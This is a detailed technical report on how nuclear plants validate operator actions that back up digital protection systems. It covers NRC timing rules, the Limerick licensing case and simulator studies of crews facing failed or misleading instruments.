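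The rule covers one error. The hypothetical crew could make two six-minute errors and still start the pump in time, after 25 minutes, but a third would make the start a minute too late. The rule also works only if the analyst has identified the worst error. If the crew refused for ten minutes to believe that all four divisions had failed, that error would take more time than the analyst allowed.

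Hunton and colleagues report that Limerick's owner set a different margin for events whose nature becomes clear only gradually. Crews had to finish within half of the time available, to allow for uncertainty in diagnosis. The NRC did not require this margin. By this standard, the invented crew would have 15 minutes and would pass with only two minutes to spare.

A margin of 17 minutes also triggers closer scrutiny. The NRC plans a more focused review of complicated situations and of actions with limited margin, and it gives less than 30 minutes as an example of limited margin. If operators have 30 minutes or less to act, the margin will be below 30 minutes however quickly they work, so the plant cannot avoid this review by lowering its estimate of the time they need.

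### A check by people who did not make the estimate

In the second phase, a group checks the estimate before the plant tests it in a full simulator. The NRC recommends this preliminary validation for new designs and complex modifications. Nobody who did the analysis should be in the group, because newcomers are more likely to notice an unwritten assumption. The two groups can still talk, especially afterwards, when the results should help the designers improve the equipment, procedures and training.

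The group includes operators, technical experts on the plant's systems and human-factors specialists. Besides timing the action, they check that the planned steps would protect the plant, that the displays and controls support each step, and that operators can reach everything they need. The instructions must also make sense to the smallest crew the plant would have, with its actual training and experience.

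The group can talk through the steps around a table, walk through them at a mock-up, draw a timeline, run a computer model, or have operators use a prototype. If a simulator of part of the control room exists, the group can run the action there in real time. When the margin is below 30 minutes, as in the invented example, the group must use at least two methods. The NRC wants the methods to differ so that they are less likely to share a bias. Two panels of experts talking through the same procedure might well make the same mistake, just as two teams of programmers might.

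In the example, the action might take 12 minutes in a walk-through at a mock-up but 15 minutes in a partial simulator, because the alarms keep interrupting the crew. The simulator time exceeds the 13-minute estimate, so the plant would have to change the displays or procedures, or raise the estimate to 15 minutes. With the higher estimate, the total would be 21 minutes, including six for an error, which would still be acceptable.

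A higher estimate also makes the final test easier to pass, because the plant will compare its crews' average time with the estimate. The analyst of a fast action has little reason to keep the estimate low, since the action will get the closer review anyway. To guard against inflated estimates, the plant must document where each time came from, and both the independent group and the NRC's reviewers examine the estimate.

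If no change makes the action fast enough, the NRC says the plant should consider automating it. If the check succeeds, the plant can send the NRC its analysis and get approval before the full simulator test. The industry asked for this sequence in 2008, when NRC staff questioned delaying the test. Under the 2016 method, an operating plant must normally complete the full test before it puts the change into effect. If its simulator is not ready, the NRC can approve the change based on a smaller test and a licence condition that sets a date for the full one. For a new reactor, the full test can be one of the checks the builder must pass after approval.

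This arrangement lets a project go ahead before its simulator exists, but a plant that fails the full test has to change its design or operating strategy late in the project, repeat the analysis and tests, and submit them again. The NRC gives this risk as the reason for a rigorous preliminary check.

### The full simulator test

The third phase, which the NRC calls integrated system validation, tests the people, procedures, equipment and software together. A crew may be unable to use a display and an alarm together during a complicated accident, even if the display meets every readability guideline and the alarm sounds as intended.

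The simulator has to reproduce the plant's own control room and respond as the plant would, in real time. The people tested are those who would perform the action. At an operating plant, every crew takes part, and the licensed operators must hold a current licence for that reactor. A new design has no licensed operators yet, so its crews can consist of people who hold or have held a licence for a reactor of the same general type. The designer tests the number of crews set in an approved plan. The tests should include crews of normal size and of the smallest size permitted.

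When operators are tested on actions outside the control room, they must work on the real equipment or an accurate copy. The test must account for travel time, poor lighting, heat or radiation, locked doors, and the need to stay in touch with the control room. It must also include any power loss or blocked route that the accident would cause.

For a backup to a digital protection system, the NRC wants the test scenarios to cover a range of common-cause failures and other digital faults, as well as failures of the displays and controls. One scenario might freeze every screen, and another might start one division of pumps and leave the others idle. Because the scenarios vary, the crew cannot simply prepare for one known failure.

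The crews' average test time must not exceed the plant's estimate, which is 13 minutes in the invented example. Each crew's time plus the margin from the analysis must also be less than the time available. With a margin of six minutes for an error and 30 minutes available, every crew has to finish in under 24 minutes.

The NRC's wording does not say whether the margin to add here is the six minutes for an error or the whole 17-minute gap. If it were 17, every crew would have to finish in under 13 minutes, and the condition on the average would be pointless. The shorter margin is therefore the more sensible reading. Three invented sets of results show what each condition catches:

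| Times of six crews (minutes) | Average | Slowest crew plus 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 17 | 12.7 | 23 | Pass |
| 11, 12, 13, 13, 14, 18 | 13.5 | 24 | Fail, average too high |
| 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 25 | 11.5 | 31 | Fail, one crew too slow |

The crews that averaged 13.5 minutes would all have started the pump in time, with at least 12 minutes left. They still fail the test because the plant's estimate was too low, which casts doubt on the rest of its analysis. The crew that took 25 minutes would also have started the pump in time, but a good average hid the fact that it had too little time left to recover from a further mistake.

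The 2008 white paper proposed the same condition on the average but let a plant test fewer crews if their times were consistent. The plant would need 95 percent confidence that the true average of all its crews was no higher than the estimate, which is hard to show with a small sample. If the six crews that averaged 12.7 minutes came from a much larger group, the group's true average could be as high as about 14.7 minutes at that confidence level, assuming the times follow a bell curve. Even a reliable average is a poor guide to the slowest crew's time. An operating plant now has to test all its crews, so crew sampling is no longer a problem, though each crew still goes through only a few of the possible accidents.

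### What six successes prove

Even if all six crews tested act in time, the chance of failure could still be high. If crews in general failed 39 percent of the time, each crew would have a 61 percent chance of success, and all six would succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.61^6). Six successes are therefore strong evidence only against failure rates above 39 percent. This figure is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* successes and no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

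| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound is an upper limit on how often crews fail, and the true rate may be far lower. To confirm by testing alone the failure rate of one in 100 that the NRC's staff assumed in 1982, a plant would need about 300 successes in a row, which few plants could arrange. Running the same six crews fifty times each would not be a valid substitute, because they would know the exercise well by the later runs.

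The calculation also assumes that the crews are independent. Crews at one plant learn from the same instructors and follow the same procedures, so a confusing step in a procedure may mislead all of them in the same accident. The six crews at Turkey Point shared instructors and procedures, and they were all responding to one type of accident. Their six successes may therefore be weaker evidence than the 39 percent figure implies.

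Counting only successes leaves out useful information. If the slowest of six crews needs 17 of the 30 minutes available, that is more reassuring than if it needs 29, though both count as successes. Analysts can use the spread of times to estimate the chance that a crew acts too late. This works best when crews that fail are just slower than the others. A crew that misunderstands the accident may never reach the right step, and analysts can learn little about how often this happens from the times of successful crews.

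### Crews that expect trouble

Simulator tests are likely to underestimate how long operators take to notice and diagnose a failure, which makes up most of the time required. They should be more accurate for the minutes spent at the controls. Operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, but on an ordinary night shift they may have gone years without seeing the protection system fail, and they have good reason to trust it. The NRC also recognises that too little work can harm performance. Operators in a highly automated plant mostly watch, and inattention may delay a task or cause them to overlook it.

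A careful test can reduce the effect. For one Limerick scenario, Hunton and colleagues froze the screens of the failed protection system instead of blanking them, so that the operators would not realise at once that all four divisions had stopped working. They also added unlikely faults to make their scenarios resemble demanding training exercises, although the crew still knew it was taking part in a test.

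The NRC's method offers three further safeguards, the most direct of which is the time margin, because it gives a surprised crew time to catch up. In the invented example, disbelief could delay a crew by 16 minutes and they could still start the pump with a minute left. But the NRC's suggested rule bases the minimum margin on the time needed to recover from an error, so a plant that provides only the minimum may give a surprised crew much less time.

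Using several methods helps if one of them draws on real events, when operators had no warning. The staff raised this in 2008, when they asked the industry how it would account for experience showing that an action took longer than the analysis assumed. Comparing results from mock-ups, partial simulators and full simulators can correct errors about screens and switches, but operators in all three know they are in an exercise. Long-term monitoring has the same limitation when it relies on training sessions, though it can show whether crews become slower over the years.

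### Keeping the action reliable

A crew that passes in the year of the upgrade may not pass ten years later. Experienced operators retire, the plant rewrites a procedure, or a new display moves the information the crew needs. In the fourth phase, the plant sets up a programme to make sure operators can still do what the safety analysis assumes.

The plant can use its existing training programme or surveys of operators to track how well crews perform the action, provided these are capable of doing so. The NRC does not expect it to repeat the full simulator test periodically. The plant also has to protect the relevant steps in its procedures from accidental changes, and make sure that anyone who modifies the control room considers the effect on the action. Designers, like operators, need training, so that they know which equipment the crew would depend on. The plant must have a formal way for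 operators to tell managers and designers about problems they find during training or normal work, and must correct those problems promptly.

The Limerick plant has an operator response time programme that lists each action by number, with the time available and the time crews need. An action is "time-critical" if the plant's licence documents depend on it, and "time-sensitive" if the time comes from the plant's risk model. Hunton and colleagues used this list to find the actions that the new controls would affect.

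Plant staff have to monitor the time available for the action as closely as the crews' performance. If the owner of the invented plant raised the reactor's power, the fuel would give off more heat after shutdown and the steam generators would boil dry sooner. Suppose the limit fell from 30 minutes to 22. The slowest of the six crews that passed took 17 minutes, and adding six minutes to allow for an error brings the total to 23. That crew would now fail, even with no change to its speed or to the switch.

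The NRC lets the plant decide how often to measure crew performance and how much decline to tolerate before acting. The plant keeps the results on site for inspectors and does not have to report them to the NRC.

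## Licensing records of three US plants

The NRC recently applied these rules to an upgrade at Limerick, a plant near Philadelphia with two boiling water reactors. The owner, Constellation, applied in September 2022 to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. It sent thirty supplementary letters before the NRC approved the change in January 2026. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the approval and the staff's safety evaluation, without the proprietary passages.

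Few companies had wanted to try this. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program, a federal research effort that supported the Limerick project, attributed their reluctance to the regulatory and financial risks they saw in going first. The US Department of Energy contributed through a $50 million cost-shared award, according to *First digital safety system upgrade for the US nuclear power sector* (Himmelstein, 2022). Exchange Monitor's *NRC approves Constellation’s nuclear plant digital upgrade* reports that Constellation plans to install the equipment in phases during refuelling outages.

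### Two systems that can start the same equipment

Limerick's new protection system combines functions that the plant had kept in separate systems, including the reactor trip, containment isolation and emergency cooling. It runs on Common Q, a Westinghouse computer platform. Most functions start only when two of the system's four divisions agree, which makes some false starts less likely. A leak in one instrument line could produce a false emergency signal in a whole division of the old design, but it produces only one vote in the new one, so Hunton and colleagues dropped that fault from one of their simulator scenarios. But a defect in Common Q could now disable all these functions together.

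The backup is a second control system on a different platform, Emerson's Ovation. It does not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, and it also handles much of the plant's everyday control. In a slide presentation, Constellation (2024) described the pair as "Two Diverse Systems with overlapping capability".

The overlap is clearest for stopping the chain reaction. Limerick already had separate equipment for a disturbance in which the normal trip fails. According to the NRC, this equipment inserts the control rods by another route if the pressure is too high or the water level too low. It also reduces the reactor's power by stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core, either immediately on high pressure or nine seconds after a low water level. If the power is still too high 118 seconds into the event, it injects a boron solution. A crew would have trouble diagnosing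 a failed trip and taking all these steps as quickly, so it makes sense to keep them automatic. These functions will move to Ovation, except for one that cut the flow of feedwater after 25 seconds, which the NRC let Constellation drop.

When Hunton and colleagues tested a total loss of the protection system on a simulator, two protective functions still worked: the isolation group that includes the main steam valves, and one of the two loops that spray water onto the core. This would fit a diverse system that starts selected cooling and isolation equipment and leaves the rest to the crew.

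The NRC concluded that if Common Q failed completely, the diverse system and the operators would together protect the plant. The operators would have independent displays and manual actions for all five critical safety functions. The NRC's conclusion rests on the coping analysis in Constellation's defence-in-depth and diversity assessment. *Review of Limerick Generating Station Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2022), Constellation's letter accompanying the analysis, had two attachments that the company withheld as proprietary. The company and its supplier had also explained their approach to diversity in a closed session, according to the agenda in Westinghouse's *Limerick Generating Station Digital Modernization Project LAR Pre-submittal Meeting* (2021). Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the calculations behind the NRC's conclusion.

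### The module that both systems share

At Limerick the shared priority module is a small device called the component interface module, and most of the pumps and valves take their commands from one. According to the NRC, each module has three inputs:

- The protection system uses the first.
- Ovation's everyday controls use the second. This input works only while the protection system sends an enabling signal, so a crew could not count on it after that system had failed.
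- The diverse protection system uses the third, which has its own wiring and the highest priority.

A command on the third input overrides the protection system and puts the equipment in its safe state, although part of the condition for this is proprietary. A failed protection system should therefore not be able to keep a pump off when the diverse system signals it to start.

But both systems send their commands through the same modules. If a hidden defect disabled every module, neither system could start the equipment connected to them. The normal reactor trip uses separate wires that run from the logic computers to the relays that release the control rods. A trip button in the control room connects to the same relays.

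Constellation sought to show that the programmable chips in the modules had no hidden defect that could cause a common failure. It simulated the chips' logic, checked it with a verification tool, and tested the modules alone and with the rest of the protection system. It also analysed the modules' circuits and the ways their components could fail.

The NRC accepted only that this work had substantially reduced the likelihood of a common failure. The staff then considered whether operators would find out promptly if one still occurred, and what they could do about it.

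A module that stopped communicating would set off an alarm for each affected division, and its equipment would appear in magenta on the displays. A module that detected its own fault would alert both the protection system and the diverse system. If a module failed to act on a command, both systems would report that the equipment had not responded. Constellation demonstrated these alarms to NRC staff on a simulator and promised a written procedure for responding to a protection-system fault.

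The alarm for an ignored command is the most useful of these because it does not require the designers to have foreseen the cause. But both systems receive a valve's position through the module that controls the valve, so a defect that falsified the position could also suppress the alarm. The operators could still see that the plant was not recovering from readings of important plant conditions that do not pass through the modules, but this might take them longer than reading an alarm.

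The module is also supposed to stop its self-test immediately when a safety command arrives. The Turkey Point sequencers failed to do this, so a reviewer who knew that history would want to see tests in which real commands arrive at every stage of the self-test.

If the modules failed together, the operators would have to shut down the plant, start core cooling, isolate the containment and remove the remaining heat by other means. Some of these actions take place outside the main control room, although point 4 of the NRC's policy normally requires the controls to be in that room. The NRC accepted these actions because it judged them feasible and reliable, existing procedures covered them, and the tests and alarms had already reduced the risk.

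| What fails in every division | Automatic backup | What operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| The Common Q computers | The diverse protection system on Ovation | Any actions it does not take, using independent displays and controls |
| The interface modules | None for equipment that takes commands only through the modules | Start cooling, isolate the containment and remove heat by other means, partly outside the control room |

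Limerick therefore relies more heavily on operators where the staff thought a common failure was unlikely than where they assumed that the computers would fail completely. The plant relies on an automatic backup if the computers fail completely.

### Seven timed actions

In February 2023 a Limerick crew of a supervisor, a technical adviser and two reactor operators spent a week at Idaho National Laboratory working with prototypes of the new screens. Hunton and colleagues put them through nine scenarios and studied seven manual actions. Limerick's licence already relied on four of these actions, and the other three came from the plant's risk model.

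| Action | Time available | Crew's time |
|---|---|---|
| Start both loops that cool the containment's water pool after a relief valve opens by mistake | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Open five relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Inject boron solution after a large pipe break, to control acidity in the pool | 13 hours | 53 seconds to carry out |
| Stop the high-pressure injection pump after a loss of all AC power | 10 minutes | Proprietary |
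| Block automatic depressurisation after a successful trip | Proprietary | 24 and 22 seconds in two scenarios |
| Lower the reactor's pressure when the water level cannot be maintained | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Block automatic depressurisation after a failed trip | Proprietary | 33 seconds |

The crew met every criterion that applied. Besides the time limits, Constellation required that actions take no longer to carry out than with the old controls, and that expert observers see no new difficulty in diagnosis.

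The published figures allow a rough estimate of the margin for only one action. Under the boron injection procedure, operators wait until three hours after the accident, so the simulator staff skipped ahead to that point. If the 13-hour limit runs from the start of the accident, the crew would have had almost ten hours to spare. This estimate is of little use for judging fast actions. The limit after a loss of AC power is 10 minutes, but the published figures don't show how much of that time the crew used.

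A single crew's success is also very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula in the previous section, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. The exercise was meant to find problems before a full test. The crew and the observers added 26 items to a list of points to resolve in the displays and procedures, bringing the total to 319. Most of the new items are proprietary.

The NRC calls for two methods of checking actions with little margin. Hunton and colleagues interpreted this generously, pointing out that three people had timed each run independently. Independent timing would catch a stopwatch error, but all three people were watching the same crew in the same simulator. An earlier exercise, in which the team estimated the times with static displays, comes closer to a second method.

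The simulator setup slowed the operators in one way and helped them in another. For many controls, the operators announced what they wanted to do and the simulator staff did it for them, which made the measured times somewhat longer. Hunton and colleagues considered the simulator's limitations either conservative or unimportant. However, when a long cascade of alarms was no longer useful to the crew, the staff silenced all alarms for the rest of the scenario, which no one would do for operators in a real accident.

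The upgrade made some of the work easier by letting operators open the five relief valves from the control room instead of an equipment room elsewhere. One operator first tried the display for the wrong division but soon corrected himself. In another scenario, automatic pressure control kept the plant stable enough that the crew didn't need to block depressurisation.

In the old control room, a supervisor could often tell what an operator was doing from where the operator stood. In the new layout, operators work mostly from screens at fixed workstations, so the supervisor has to rely on large shared displays and on what the operators report.

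### When the whole protection system failed

None of the four actions from the licence was meant to compensate for a digital common-cause failure. The timings mostly show whether operators could do their existing jobs with new controls. The ninth scenario was much more relevant to human backup, because a steam line broke inside the containment while Common Q failed in all four divisions.

Each operator's workstation had five touchscreens, four for the protection system's divisions and one for Ovation. The failure made the four protection screens useless. According to Hunton and colleagues, the crew used the Ovation displays and the remaining conventional instruments to work out which equipment was still available, then brought the plant to a safe condition with that equipment.

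The crew reported a higher workload and a poorer grasp of the situation, and the supervisor and one of the operators had trouble telling which indications still worked. Nobody opened the overview display that the designers had made for this situation, although it was one click away.

Hunton and colleagues attributed this to unfamiliarity and said that training and the full simulator test would include a loss of the protection system. Unfamiliarity is a plausible explanation, since the crew was using prototype displays without formal training. But the problem may return, because operators will use the overview display mainly in exercises.

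The scenario also had no time limit for recovery because, as Hunton and colleagues explained, a total loss of Common Q is beyond the design basis. The timed action was opening the relief valves, which the crew did as the procedure directed. It made no difference to the simulated plant because the steam line break had already lowered the pressure. The run therefore supports the claim that a crew can find and use the diverse controls, but it does not test whether the crew would be quick enough in an accident that depended on them.

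### What the NRC required and what it accepted

The NRC added one new condition, which Constellation had proposed, to Limerick's licences. The company must finish testing and analysing how well critical hardware withstands earthquakes, electromagnetic interference and the conditions in the plant before it restarts the reactor with the new system. The staff had noted 51 differences between the production hardware and the test specimens, and 68 anomalies in the electromagnetic tests.

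The approval does not make a full simulator test of the crews a condition, though the NRC's guidance still calls for one. Hunton and colleagues planned such a test with a different crew and replacements for other members of the validation team.

The NRC also agreed to remove the manual trip and the protection system's manual start functions from the technical specifications, the part of the licence that lists which equipment must work. Constellation argued that no accident analysis relied on these functions and that they contributed little to the plant's risk. The plant will still test them under its own quality programme. Apart from the trip button, these controls depend on the protection system's computers, so they could not back up those computers if they failed.

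A manual action can be essential to the analysis of common-cause failure but have little formal status elsewhere in the licence, because the accident analyses that determine the technical specifications assume that the automatic protection works. A separate analysis of an event beyond the design basis covers the actions needed when it fails.

Constellation also wanted continuous self-checks to replace many periodic tests. The NRC allowed this for much of the system but kept manual tests for parts that the self-checks do not cover, including the connection from the interface modules to the pumps and valves.

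On 12 February 2026 the NRC issued a correction to the two licence amendments. For at least one function, the January approval had removed the option of using risk estimates to decide how long faulty equipment may stay out of service. In July 2026 Constellation asked to restore that option. Its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026) cites both the January approval and the correction.

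The approval has some value as evidence, because specialists spent more than three years on the case, had access to material that the public cannot see, and made Constellation do further work. But they had to judge Constellation's argument without any record of Limerick crews facing a real failure of the new system, because the plant had not yet installed it. Approval therefore means that Constellation persuaded the NRC that operators could do what the analysis requires. Neither the approval nor one crew's week in Idaho shows how often they would succeed.

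### Oconee and Diablo Canyon

Two earlier projects seem to have relied less on operators. Oconee, a pressurised water reactor plant in South Carolina, reportedly added separate automatic equipment to start emergency injection if its new digital protection system failed, probably because the largest pipe breaks leave too little time for operators to start it by hand.

At Turkey Point, another pressurised water plant, the slowest simulator crew had less than a minute to spare even under the longer time limit. An owner with so little margin could spend years defending a manual action and still leave it in doubt. An automatic backup avoids that dispute, but the plant must then buy, test and maintain another system.

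Diablo Canyon, a pressurised water plant in California, already had digital protection equipment, and its earlier analysis reportedly relied on operators in some accidents if that equipment failed. The planned replacement appears to have combined two different technologies within the protection system. If a defect disabled one, the other would still act automatically in those accidents, so the owner could stop relying on operators for them without adding a separate backup system.

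Limerick's owner faced different costs. The plant already needed a second system for disturbances in which the normal trip fails. An early design study, the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Vendor-Independent Design Requirements for a Boiling Water (BWR) Reactor Safety System Upgrade*, proposed putting that function and any diverse protection on the same non-safety platform. Once the company was buying such a platform, adding a few automatic functions to it was probably much cheaper than building a separate backup.

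The time available still limited which actions Limerick could leave to operators. The plant's emergency cooling is designed to work without operator action for the first ten minutes after a pipe breaks. A digital failure takes away some of that automatic protection, and the crew must perform every function that the diverse system does not restore. None of the three plants can use a cheaper manual solution for a function needed within seconds. If the crew has half an hour, the owner can weigh the cost of more automation against the work of proving, and continuing to prove, that operators will act in time.

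## Simulator experiments with failed automation and misleading instruments

When the whole protection system failed in the Limerick exercise, the supervisor and one operator had trouble telling which displays still worked. That exercise involved one crew on one occasion, but other researchers have put several crews through the same accident, with working instruments in one version and misleading ones in another.

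An operator who takes over when automatic protection fails has to notice that an automatic action has not happened, work out what is wrong from displays that may be partly false, and then carry out an action learned in training. In the experiments, crews spent most of their time on diagnosis and seldom had much trouble with the action itself. When nothing in the control room clearly indicated the fault, they sometimes didn't notice it until it was too late.

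### Fourteen crews and a ruptured tube

The International HRA Empirical Study, held at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimate how often people will fail at a task. The organisers asked analysts to predict how crews would do and compared the predictions with what happened. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for every task, and the NRC's report on the pilot phase gives the crews' times for one of them.

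Fourteen crews of three licensed operators came to Halden in late 2006. Their own plant had conventional panels, but the simulator reproduced a French pressurised water reactor operated from computer screens, so each crew first had about eight hours of training on the differences. The crews then handled two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version.

One accident was the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam side of the plant. The crew has to identify which of the three generators is damaged, close its steam outlets and stop feeding it water. In the basic version, radiation alarms sounded almost at once, and the crews knew the accident well because they normally practised it twice a year.

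In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment. The reactor tripped automatically and the valves on the main steam lines closed, as designed. The experimenters also made the remaining radiation indications on the steam side fail, without telling the crews. The best clue left was that the water level in the damaged steam generator kept rising.

In the plain version, the time limit was 20 minutes from the start of the leak, and 13 of the 14 crews met it. The crews took 10 to 21 minutes, with a median of 15. In the complex version, the limit was 25 minutes, and only seven crews met it. All 14 took longer than they had in the plain version, with times of 20 to 45 minutes and a median of about 26.

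The crew that missed the limit in the plain version met it in the complex one. The crew that took 45 minutes in the complex version had needed only 14 in the plain one, slightly faster than the median. A plant that timed its crews only in a familiar accident could therefore misjudge which crews would struggle in a confusing one.

### Where the minutes went

The NRC's report gives separate times for diagnosing the rupture and isolating the generator. After opening the general emergency procedure, crews took an average of seven minutes to switch to the tube-rupture procedure in the plain version and almost 21 in the complex one. They then took an average of five minutes to isolate the generator in the plain version and six in the complex one, so diagnosis accounts for about 14 of the 15 extra minutes.

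The delay came largely from step 19 of the procedure, where crews check for radiation in samples from the steam generators, in the steam lines, or in the air drawn from the condenser. In the plain version, all 14 crews found radiation and switched to the right procedure. In the complex version, most crews found none and carried on. Few of them, if any, considered that the closed valves would keep radioactive steam from reaching the monitors in the steam lines.

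Two or three minutes later, the crews reached the procedure step for deciding whether to stop the emergency injection of water into the reactor. Six crews began the procedure for stopping it. Two of these read its reference page carefully, saw that the high water level pointed to a ruptured tube, and switched procedures. The other four had to go back to the general procedure. Only five of the 14 crews found a procedure step that guided or confirmed their decision. Most of the others reasoned from the water level.

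In one crew, the reactor operator suggested that a tube had ruptured, but the supervisor wanted to move towards stopping the injection. Neither could explain why the level was rising without radiation, and they settled the matter only after long discussions. The slowest crew changed procedures only once it had a radiation reading for the damaged generator.

The versions differed in the broken steam pipe as well as the missing radiation signals, so crews had a second accident to explain. The pipe break helped in one way, since the immediate trip sent crews to the emergency procedure sooner. The 14 extra minutes are the combined effect of both complications, and the experiment cannot determine how much each contributed.

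When operators are the backup to a digital system, the lesson about the procedure may matter more than the exact number of minutes. An emergency procedure takes the crew through a series of questions about instrument readings. If a common-cause failure removes or falsifies one of those readings, a crew that follows the procedure correctly can still take the wrong branch. An analyst can check for this in advance by going through the procedure twice, once with the affected readings missing and once with them false.

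### A valve that looked closed

Later in the complex version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then closed it. A relief valve remained partly open, and the crew had five minutes to order the block valve, a second valve in the same line, closed. The position indicator correctly showed "open" for half the crews and showed "closed" for the other half.

All seven crews with the true reading gave the order in time, and all seven with the false reading failed to. The equipment, the required action and the time limit were the same for both groups. If the indicator had made no difference and the crews had been divided by chance, the probability of all seven failures falling in the group with the false reading would have been 1 in 3,432.

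The crews that saw "closed" could still have worked out from the plant's behaviour that the indication was wrong, but they had only five minutes to start doubting a valve they believed they had just closed. Their difficulty was noticing that there was a fault to diagnose.

### Gauges stuck above the limit

The other accident was a total loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators. Without it, the generators boil dry and can no longer cool the reactor. The last resort is bleed and feed, in which operators start the safety injection pumps by hand and open the relief valves, so that cool water enters the reactor while hot coolant escapes. According to the procedure, they should do this when the water level in two of the three generators falls below 12 percent, or when the reactor's pressure rises because the generators remove too little heat.

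In the complex version, the level gauges on two generators stuck slightly above 12 percent while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that waited for two gauges to drop below 12 percent would have waited indefinitely. A pump still running in the condensate system was a further distraction. It seemed able to supply water if the crew lowered the pressure in the generators, but it was too weak to deliver any before the generators ran dry.

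Because of simulator problems, the researchers could use results from only ten crews. In the plain version, all ten started bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry. In the complex version, three crews did so, and the other seven started within 25 minutes after the generators ran dry, which was the study's later limit.

A stuck gauge shows a steady, plausible reading with no sign that it is false, like the frozen pressure reading in the invented example at the start.

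Liao and colleagues report that some operators in the two studies followed procedures exactly even when this worked against goals they understood well, for instance by waiting for conditions to worsen until a written criterion applied. They suggest that people under stress may do this to reduce how much they have to think. Following procedures closely protects a crew from its own mistakes in most emergencies, so a plant can't simply train operators to depart from them. But it can give operators a second criterion that relies on a different instrument.

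The three comparisons from Halden follow the same pattern:

| Task | State of the instruments | Crews that missed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | Working | 1 of 14 |
| | Radiation indications missing | 7 of 14 |
| Close off the leaking relief valve | Indicator correctly showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
| | Indicator falsely showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Working | 0 of 10 |
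| | Two of three level gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |

In total, crews missed the limit in 1 of 31 attempts with good information and 21 of 31 with bad information. The attempts are not independent, because the same crews appear several times. Two of the three complex tasks also had other complications. Even so, a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

### Known actions went much better

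Once a crew had identified the tube rupture, it had to cool the reactor quickly, lower its pressure and, in the plain version, stop the emergency injection. Crews had practised these actions and had procedures to guide them. They missed the criterion in only four of 70 attempts, two of 28 in the complex version and two of 42 in the plain version, so a confusing start made little difference once the crew was in the right procedure.

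Some of these actions were less simple than they appear from the counts. Liao and colleagues found that crews had difficulty controlling the drop in pressure, and that analysts tended to underestimate this difficulty. Some crews also missed a required step when isolating the damaged generator, partly because the simulator differed from their own plant. But such slips were usually easier to correct than misunderstandings of the accident, which had more serious consequences.

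These results support the NRC's warning about timing estimates that focus on the controls. The physical steps of isolating a generator would typically take under three minutes. Even if better switches halved that time, a crew would save much less time than it might lose by misreading the accident.

### Four American crews

A later study repeated the approach with four crews on a US plant's training simulator. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) is the full report, and Liao and colleagues compared the results with those from Halden.

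The first scenario began with a loss of all main feedwater. Three of the four emergency feedwater pumps failed after starting. The fourth ran and its meter showed full flow, but an open recirculation valve diverted the water before it reached the steam generators. The control room had no indicator for that valve. The computer display that was meant to signal lost cooling gave no warning because it relied on the same flow reading. To succeed, a crew had to disbelieve the meter, notice that the generators were still losing water, and start bleed and feed.

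All four crews did so in time. They had tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic trip, which gave them 45 minutes for bleed and feed instead of 13. A false reading is much less dangerous when the crew has time to see that other readings contradict it.

The crews did worse in the second half of the scenario. As soon as they restored feedwater, a tube ruptured in the first generator to receive it. The incoming water hid the rise in level caused by the rupture, and the radiation monitors initially detected nothing because there was so little steam flow. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the generator and keep its pressure low enough within about 40 minutes. In a separate scenario with a plain tube rupture, all three crews with usable results succeeded, but they had two to three hours, so the difference in results reflects the extra time as well as the hidden signals.

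The remaining scenario depended more on the crew noticing the problem. An electrical panel failed, which set off many alarms and forced the crew to control several systems by hand. When the reactor tripped, the pumps that cooled the main coolant pumps' seals also became unavailable. The crew had to stop the main coolant pumps within a minute of establishing that the seals had lost all cooling. It also had to start a backup pump before the seals passed 230°F (110°C), to prevent a reactor coolant leak. The panel failure was unrelated to the seals but kept the operators busy, and all four crews failed the task.

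This happened because crews had to pick out the important information from a great deal of other information, and it did not require any instrument to give a false reading. Crews would probably face the same difficulty after a common-cause failure in a system that also feeds the alarms. This supports the NRC staff's objection to the industry's 2008 proposal, which assumed that two alarms would lead a crew to the right procedure almost at once.

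### How well analysts predicted the results

The analysts in the Halden study estimated the chance of failure for each task in an accident before they saw how crews had handled that accident. However, they had already discussed the crews' tube-rupture results by the time they turned to the loss of feedwater. Twelve teams joined the pilot phase, using methods applied in the United States, Europe and South Korea. Their estimates for a single task in the tube-rupture scenarios typically differed by a factor of about 30 to 100, even after Liao and colleagues had removed the highest and lowest. No method was consistently more cautious than the others.

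Most analysts recognised which tasks would be hardest, but a notable number underestimated the chance of failure on those tasks, including the ones with the false valve indicator and the tube rupture without radiation signals. The US study found the same tendency. A digital common-cause failure could create tasks like these, so analysts would be most likely to underestimate the chance of operator failure when an underestimate would be most dangerous.

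The analysts were too pessimistic, however, about the second chance to start bleed and feed. All seven crews that missed the first limit met the second, although many analysts had assumed that missing the first would make a crew more likely to miss the second. The crews acted soon after the generators had run dry, when they had more evidence than before, some of it hard to mistake. This is encouraging for accidents with a long time limit, but it doesn't help if the first limit is the only one that counts.

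### How crews catch a bad instrument

The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025), prepared mainly by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, reviews experiments on faulty sensors and displays. It updates a 2010 draft, and several of the experiments are much older than the report. The review found few studies of how degraded digital equipment affects people, and many of those focus on sensors.

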